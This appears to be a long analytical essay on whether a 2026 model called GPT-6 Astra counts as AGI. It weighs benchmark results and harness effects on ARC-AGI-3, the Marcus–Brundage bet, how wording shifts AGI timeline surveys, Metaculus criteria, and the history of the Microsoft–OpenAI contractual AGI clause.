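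The pattern is plausible, but the percentages don't establish it. OpenAI compares Astra with other models and not with people, so we can't tell whether an office worker would score above or below 41.4% on AutomationBench. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks and covers only tasks that need no internet connection. Each figure is also Astra's best result across all reasoning-effort settings, so a single setting might not produce all of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

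Astra wasn't ahead on everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Anyone who dates AGI to Astra's release should be able to say what Astra could do that Fable 5.1 couldn't. At the time, Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 looked like the best answer.

### Two scores from the same games

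An ARC-AGI-3 game is a turn-based puzzle on a two-dimensional grid. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

A language model plays through a series of requests. It receives the current grid, replies with an action, receives the next grid, and so on. What it knows at each step depends on what the harness sends it, and this turned out to matter a great deal. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, the company looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found two reasons:

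1. After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.
2. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves too.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction" to summarise old messages instead of dropping them. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

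According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it deliberately leaves out company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly. But when Astra came out, it tested the model both with and without such settings, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The score rose to 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

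With the adapter, Astra's reasoning setting also made little difference to its scores, which ranged from 96.7% with reasoning off to 99.9% at the "high" setting. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the lowest came at the "low" setting, not with reasoning off. For these games, keeping earlier reasoning available seems to have helped more than reasoning longer about each move.

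### Which system are we judging?

"Astra" could mean the trained model, the model with the memory features that OpenAI sells with it, or the model with programming tools as well. ARC Prize tested the last of these in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

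The standard harness doesn't reproduce the human conditions either. The human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, but the harness prevents models from doing so. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The harness seems a reasonable way to compare models, but solving the games with it seems an odd requirement for AGI, because a person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too.

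If we want to know what AI can do in the world, we should judge the whole system, because nobody uses a bare model. But engineers may build their own understanding of a task into the harness, and the model then gets the credit. OpenAI has a fairly good defence against this concern. It says its two changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3 and are the same settings it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product.

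Other harnesses are borderline cases. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved every level with a harness that turns each grid into text, saves the history in a file and lets the model search it and run programs. ARC Prize lists the same model at about 30%. A good harness can make more difference than a new generation of models, so anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its 99.9% may have to say the same of an older model in a better harness. One could test how much of the generality comes from the harness by using it, unchanged, on tasks its makers never had in mind.

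### Why a full score isn't proof

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It has strong evidence that Astra learns *these games* efficiently. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. This excludes people who gave up, which if anything makes the baseline harder to beat. With the adapter, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

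This result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that AI might solve the games but would need far more trial and error than people. Instead, the results were closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A critic who denied that AGI exists because AI played inefficiently should now give up that reason.

"Efficiently" here means in few actions, though, not at low cost. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay for almost 1,500 human attempts. The measure also leaves out everything a model learned before the game began. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of this prior learning by using games that require only the basic knowledge people have without special training.

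The larger gap is between these games and "any skill". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Running a school or negotiating a lease has none of these features. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to find things that people can do and AI can't, and it replaces them as AI improves. Failing one is good evidence that a system is not AGI by ARC Prize's definition, but passing one shows only that the system can do what that benchmark tests. This is why ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, and why it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI now.

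Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects that other gaps remain. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is testable, but it concerns whether Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, one of the strictest proposed standards for AGI.

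### The Marcus–Brundage test

If passing ARC-AGI-3 isn't enough, a bet made in December 2024 might offer a test that is. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms agreed by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI.

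They say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". Going by the order of their list, the groups are:

- follow a new film, including when to laugh; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within a few hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
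- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges decides. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed if it takes modest resources. The suggested amount is a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

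A reader objected in the comments that very few people can write Pulitzer-worthy books or make Nobel-worthy discoveries, so these tasks require something closer to superintelligence. Forrester makes the same complaint. The arithmetic supports this objection, because a system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the four hardest, and hardly any human could meet that standard.

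It can still be a good test, because passing it could be enough to establish AGI without being necessary for AGI. Winning an Olympic marathon is excellent evidence that someone is fit, but most fit people couldn't do it. It would be a mistake to infer from a failure that a system isn't AGI, and Marcus comes close to doing so when he uses the ten tasks to answer Huang. A system might learn new games faster than most people and still fall well short of eight tasks, and then neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the bet would settle whether it was AGI.

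*Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus credits Astra with one or two of the ten tasks. That may be too low. Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, although the agreed trial requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The ARC games are relevant to the video-game task, though "almost any new video game" covers much more than grid puzzles. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. Specialists would have to judge whether a result like that shifts a paradigm. The tasks involving films, obituaries and legal briefs are difficult mainly because Astra must never make anything up, and a few good examples can't show that it never does.

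### The verdicts, definition by definition

In March, Huang described AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he didn't mention this definition when he announced that AGI had arrived. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that Astra could in theory create such a company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until someone builds one with only an AI model, or an agent builds one alone.

With that test added, the main definitions give these results:

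| Definition or test | Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competent at tasks its makers never planned | New games, mathematics, programming, office work | Met | Criterion: is breadth enough? |
| Forrester's first stage | Builds tools, learns and collaborates under close supervision | Does all three, the last one poorly | Barely met | Criterion: is the bar too low? |
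| Imitation Game | Passes for a person in conversation | Earlier GPT models only | Untested | Criterion: does passing show intelligence? |
| ARC Prize's definition | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Beats the human baseline on 96% of game levels | Untested outside the games | Evidence |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Solves the games with only its own notes | 62.7% | Unmet | Criterion: which system counts? |
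| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous and better than humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% and 59.3% on tests of work, with no human scores | Untested | Both |
| Level 2 in Levels of AGI | As good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Scores on some tasks, few comparisons with people | Untested | Evidence |
| The ten-ability score | 100 out of 100, including long-term memory | Learning ends with the session | Probably unmet | Evidence |
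| Marcus–Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | One or two, according to Marcus | Unmet so far | Both |
| Huang's test of March 2026 | Creates a $1 billion company | None | Untested | Evidence |
| Coffee test | Makes coffee in a stranger's home | None, and Astra has no body | Unmet | Criterion: must AGI do physical work? |

More testing of Astra would hardly help with the five rows marked "criterion". Two people could watch it play every ARC game with both harnesses, agree about each move, and still disagree about which score to use. For the four rows marked "evidence", someone could gather what is missing. Level 2, for example, needs results from skilled adults on the same tasks. These would be expensive to collect, but it is clear what to look for.

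OpenAI's charter is harder because it has both problems. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The charter also doesn't specify how reliable the system has to be, which matters a lot for Astra. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. An employer who can easily check the work and discard the failures might accept the lower rate, but one who can't check it would want far better than 80%.

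Whether Astra has memory may also depend partly on the criterion used. An experimental feature in OpenAI's Codex lets Astra keep notes during long projects and search its earlier work when its context window fills up. If OpenAI extended this to everything a user does with Astra, the model might remember a client's preferences for months without having learned anything the way a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count this as another workaround rather than as memory.

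Based on the public evidence, Johnson doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason not to give a single verdict. But most of the rows have a criterion clear enough to apply, and their verdicts can be correct even if nobody agrees which row should be called AGI.

### What newer models have changed

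Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 soon stopped being unusual. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, a score of 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, all from November 2026. It lists the original GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the run with preserved reasoning, so these scores don't settle whether any newer model can solve the games with the standard harness. They do weaken the case for dating AGI's arrival to Astra's release, since models from three companies now have similar scores.

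The last of Marcus and Brundage's tasks also looks closer to being met. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It would still have to pass the 20-paper trial, and the other tasks on the list would need judging. These results strengthen some of the verdicts in the table but don't change any from unmet to met.

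Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who tests new models on his own projects, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, hack some hardware and do original academic research. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mollick settled on calling the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

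## How survey and forecast answers change with the wording

If definitions matter as much as the verdicts on Astra suggest, similar people should give different answers when they receive different definitions. The nearest thing to an experiment on this is an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those successfully contacted, had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

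### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues didn't ask about "AGI". They asked when one of two milestones would be reached:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labor:** the same is true of every occupation.

For both questions, the researchers told participants to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They assigned questions at random. Some participants got the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, according to the organisers' page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The researchers analysed 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

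Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average reaches 50%, with the results of two earlier surveys for comparison:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
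| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These dates are when the participants' average probability reaches 50%, not the dates a typical participant gave. Someone who answers "never" lowers the average in every year. If four in ten people saw no chance of a milestone this century, the other six would have to average 83% before the combined forecast reached 50%.

The order of the dates is odd. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. So for any year *t* we would expect

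P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

The combined forecasts reverse that order, with a gap of 69 years, even though the two descriptions are of nearly the same event. Where participants had studied made a much smaller difference. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### What could explain the gap

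The result shows that wording can move answers by decades, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because the questions differed in other ways too. Only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

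The survey told participants to think about feasibility, so the delay between inventing a machine and putting it to work should not explain the difference between the answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), however, write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the estimate for full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some participants may have thought of adoption despite the instruction, perhaps because it is hard to imagine automated surgery without imagining hospitals that buy it. Others may believe that a job involves more than its tasks, or may simply have been inconsistent. The results don't show which explanation applies to which participants, or whether any one researcher holds inconsistent views, because nobody answered both questions.

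The survey also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the participants named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. Both halves had the same definition, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap. Many participants probably had no settled opinion, since only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when such AI would arrive.

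This makes it harder to tell whether the dispute is about a word or about facts. Two researchers may give different dates because one has been thinking about spreadsheets and the other about surgery, and each might give the other's answer if asked the other's question. It helps to ask people the same thing in several ways and see whether their answers change, but barring the word "AGI" doesn't help with this problem.

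People also disagree widely under a single definition. Predictions for high-level machine intelligence covered a very wide range, and the larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise without bringing individual predictions closer together. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement over timelines, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. This seems right for forecasts, but people have less room to disagree about what a model does today if they can try it out.

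The forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. Participants expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon".

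### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their views from April and May 2026. This time the question used the term "AGI" and defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Under this definition, the system could cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour.

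The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI, but it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts gave a conditional probability of 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 0.6. So the even-chance date lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians from separate answers.)

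In most respects this AGI is an easier target than high-level machine intelligence. It needn't do physical work, it can fall short on a tenth of the tasks and it can cost more than a person. The panel also answered after two and a half years of rapid progress. Yet its forecast is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, and the definition can't explain why. The panel includes many people who aren't AI researchers, and they may expect slower progress.

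The wording of the question may also have made the forecast date later. The Institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. A forecast of what people will say also differs from the probability that what they say is true. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presented the panel, a commenter pointed out that an election model that predicts 55% of the vote for a candidate doesn't give that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The Institute had reported forecasts of the panel's future opinions as though they were probabilities, and it changed the wording.

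The same survey included a question that can be settled by measurement, without a panel vote. It asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. For 80% success, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters can learn from such a question within weeks, but a forecast of the panel's agreement about AGI may take decades to check.

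Who answers a survey can matter as much as how the question is worded. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in its 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. These forecasters had chosen to take part, and the organisers call their timelines fairly aggressive. They weren't obviously better informed than people with longer timelines. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, those who expected this kind of AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it later. Evidently, people can be good at forecasting next year's benchmark scores and still disagree widely about what those scores will lead to.

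### What Metaculus counts as general AI

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has had two questions on general AI open since 2020, each with a detailed list of criteria. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier target, and Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the harder one. In both cases a single system has to do everything on the list:

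| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Exams | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average; 90% on interview-level programming problems |
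| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |
| Forecast, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Forecast, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

More than 1,700 people have made forecasts on each question, so the gap of about three years between the current dates is a fair measure of how much the criteria matter to these forecasters. The gap was nearly six years in October 2025. The forecast date for general AI has moved much further over a longer period. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a forecast of 2055 as of January 2022.

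In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was two years away. In June 2026, after many new models, it was still two years away, at June 2028. A lack of ability probably isn't the main reason. To qualify, a system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly had more. Someone also has to run all the tests on one system and publish the results. A model could therefore be capable of everything on the list without settling the question, so the forecast is partly a guess about whether anyone will do the testing and publish it.

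The harder question may have the opposite fault, with criteria that are too weak. A system could hold a convincing two-hour conversation, pass the exams and build the car, but be unable to manage a project for a month. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market that uses play money, gave a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak. Its creator worried that a model unable to develop new capabilities for itself might still pass. But the market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI, so it still depends on the personal judgement that the criteria were supposed to replace.

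It is also unclear how closely forecasters read the criteria. Some may be predicting when a system will meet them, including the model car task, and others when something that fits their own idea of "general AI" will arrive. If a newspaper then reports the date as a forecast of "AGI", readers who haven't seen the criteria will interpret it in their own ways.

### Betting on an announcement

A forecasting question can avoid defining AGI by asking whether a company will claim to have built it. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved as "no". In October 2025, the forecast on another Metaculus question was a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI.

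These questions still need a definition of "claim". OpenAI's mention of an "AGI era" in September 2026 could count as one because it implies that AGI exists, but a strict reader could object that OpenAI never called Astra AGI. No prediction market seems to have had to settle the matter. The answer would have been little evidence about Astra, since a company may have commercial or legal reasons to claim AGI early or to avoid claiming it.

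### Asking whether AGI already exists

Surveys from 2025 or 2026 that ask directly whether AGI already exists, with or without a definition, are hard to find. Public polls tend to cover attitudes. For example, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in an October poll. That figure doesn't show what they think AI can do.

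YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) comes closer. In November, YouGov asked Americans whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. People can answer that without any opinion about AGI. But AI had already solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so a "no" could come from someone who hadn't heard about this or from someone who thinks humans would have solved them eventually.

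To separate disagreement about meaning from disagreement about ability, a survey would need several kinds of question:

1. Ask one random group whether AGI exists, without a definition. Ask other groups the same question, each with a different definition.
2. Describe imaginary systems in full and ask everyone which of them are AGI. One might do a day of expert accounting without a mistake but forget its clients overnight. The description fixes the facts, so different answers must come from different standards.
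3. Ask how likely a named model is to complete particular jobs, such as a month of bookkeeping without correction.
4. Repeat some questions in another form, to find out how much each person's answers vary with the wording.

A simple calculation would then show how much of the disagreement the definition accounts for. If a share *p* of a group says that AGI exists, two people picked at random from it disagree with probability

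D = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose half the people given no definition say yes, so D is 0.5. With a lenient definition 90% say yes, and with a strict one 10% do. D is 0.18 in each of these two groups, so supplying a definition removes nearly two-thirds of the disagreement. If half of each group still said yes, it would remove none.

The choice of definitions could easily distort the survey's results. If the survey defined AGI only as AI that beats every human at everything, almost everyone would agree that it doesn't exist, and the whole dispute would look like a matter of definition. The researchers should use definitions that people on both sides already hold. They also shouldn't treat all the remaining disagreement as factual, because people can read a phrase like "most economically valuable work" in different ways. Respondents' answers about the imaginary systems would help show how often that happens.

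## When contracts, sales and reputations depend on the label

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI put a phrase nearly identical to "most economically valuable work" into a contract. Different interpretations of the phrase can at most make a survey's results less clear, but in the contract they could have been worth billions of dollars.

### A licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but its founders soon discussed ways to raise more money than donors would give. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Elon Musk's testimony that they considered a for-profit arm that would have limited profits and cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, so he had an interest in describing the talks that way. But OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft did treat AGI as the point where ordinary business would stop.

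When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for research, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to. By 2023 OpenAI was describing the limit more exactly, in a statement that VentureBeat quotes. Its board would decide when it had "attained AGI", and such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". (IP is intellectual property, such as the models and the methods for making them.) According to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarises, the aim was to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use.

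The contract became public years later, as an exhibit in Musk's case. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) says that the 36-page contract uses the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word. Brockman had set a much higher bar in the public announcement, where he described a system that would master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, like a tool that "combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system could do most paid work better than people without having Bach's skills. A reader of the announcement alone would therefore have expected Microsoft's rights to last much longer than a reader of the contract would.

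Some Microsoft executives disliked the clause from the start. They thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company was too far behind in AI to refuse, according to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. GeekWire's account of the court filings includes a June 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far ahead Google was. The clause mattered more as the investment grew. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft had committed another $10 billion by 2024, but OpenAI's board, on which it had no seat, could still deny it access to the most valuable technology.

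### A definition in dollars

The two companies later added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information on their 2023 agreement. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The contract's term for this was "sufficient AGI", according to Futurism.

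The test is a strange account of intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term. Microsoft had agreed to a cap on its profits and risked losing its rights before it reached the cap. Under the test, OpenAI couldn't end those rights until a system was capable of earning investors everything they were due. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies.

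The test was still hard to apply, because someone would have to forecast the profits and decide how many years of them to count. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away. But the reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate the profits, and gives no period. A product that could earn $5 billion a year would take twenty years to generate $100 billion, while one that could earn $50 billion a year would take two.

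The threshold might have moved as well. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, which California Insider reports from the trial, put the target return on the company's $13 billion at $92 billion, rising by an extra 20% a year from 2025. Four such increases would bring it to

$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion

before any adjustment for inflation. If the AGI test followed the investors' entitlement, as the reported wording suggests, the same model could have been closer to AGI in 2025 than in 2029.

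Accounts conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose at this stage. The Information's source said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. GeekWire says a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The companies' next announcement supports GeekWire's account, because it says Microsoft's rights "now" include models after AGI.

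### A panel, then fixed dates

In 2025, according to OODA Loop's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Each view suited the company of the person who held it. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

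They signed a new agreement that October. As OpenAI (2025) set out, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Some of Microsoft's rights no longer depended on AGI at all, while others still did. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision, which replaced the remaining AGI conditions on payments and licences with dates:

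| Right or rule | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | The announcement requires no decision |
| Microsoft's use of models and products | Only those short of AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Until AGI | Neither is exclusive |
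| Microsoft's use of confidential research methods | Only those short of AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Terms covered only technology short of AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed, with limits on computing power before a declaration if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

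"Research" covered models meant only for internal use and the methods used to develop models, but not the weights, the architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models. So verification would not have taken away the models that Microsoft was already selling.

At its 2025 revenue, OpenAI would still have saved about $4 billion a year from a verified declaration of AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the revenue share as roughly 20%, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion.

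The panel dealt with a conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer be the only judge of a claim that would save it money. It did much less about the vague definition of AGI. Transformer noted that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Fortune's summary of the deal, for example, gives OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better, whereas the charter requires a system to outperform humans and doesn't restrict the work to cognitive tasks. A model that equalled office workers but couldn't do physical work might meet Fortune's version and fail the charter's.

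Even with an agreed wording, the experts would have had to choose the tasks, the people to compare the model with, and the acceptable error rate. Their ruling, binding on two companies, would have been partly a finding about a model and partly a decision about how to use a word. The clause could still have been enforced, since courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" all the time. But courts have many earlier cases to guide them, and the panel would have had none.

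The companies kept this arrangement for only half a year. In a joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Under terms announced by the end of April, the payments were to continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and found that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. This inference went a little beyond the published terms, because the announcement doesn't mention AGI or research methods. In September, though, Brockman confirmed that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

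The companies had first added a judge to decide whether AGI had arrived, then made that decision unnecessary by setting fixed dates. The fixed dates also removed a financial risk for both companies. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have kept paying Microsoft until AGI appeared, perhaps into the 2040s, while Microsoft would have lost income if AGI had appeared in 2027.

But a date doesn't provide all the protection the original clause was meant to give. If a system that can do nearly all human work arrives in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for four more years, which the 2019 contract was supposed to prevent. The two companies could reach a deal without defining AGI because they stopped making the protection depend on what the technology could do. A government or charity that wants protection from a particular kind of AI still needs to describe it.

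### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Four months after the revision, several well-known people declared AGI within days of one another. An essay on Huxiu begins with Musk, who said at the start of September that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all digital work, meaning any task that doesn't require physically changing the world. His forecast gave a date and a description, so people could check it without agreeing on what to call the result.

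Altman was less enthusiastic about the word. Information Age quotes him on the podcast *Sources* calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". According to The Decoder, he had already called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before his company signed the agreement that made billions of dollars depend on it.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's account of the press briefing, where Brockman admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more direct in an interview with the newsletter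 Stratechery, which AGI Society cites, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Information Age also reports that one reason Brockman thought especially important was Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. That is at least a claim about ability, but it isn't a definition, since a system could fill out forms very fast and be unable to do most other jobs.

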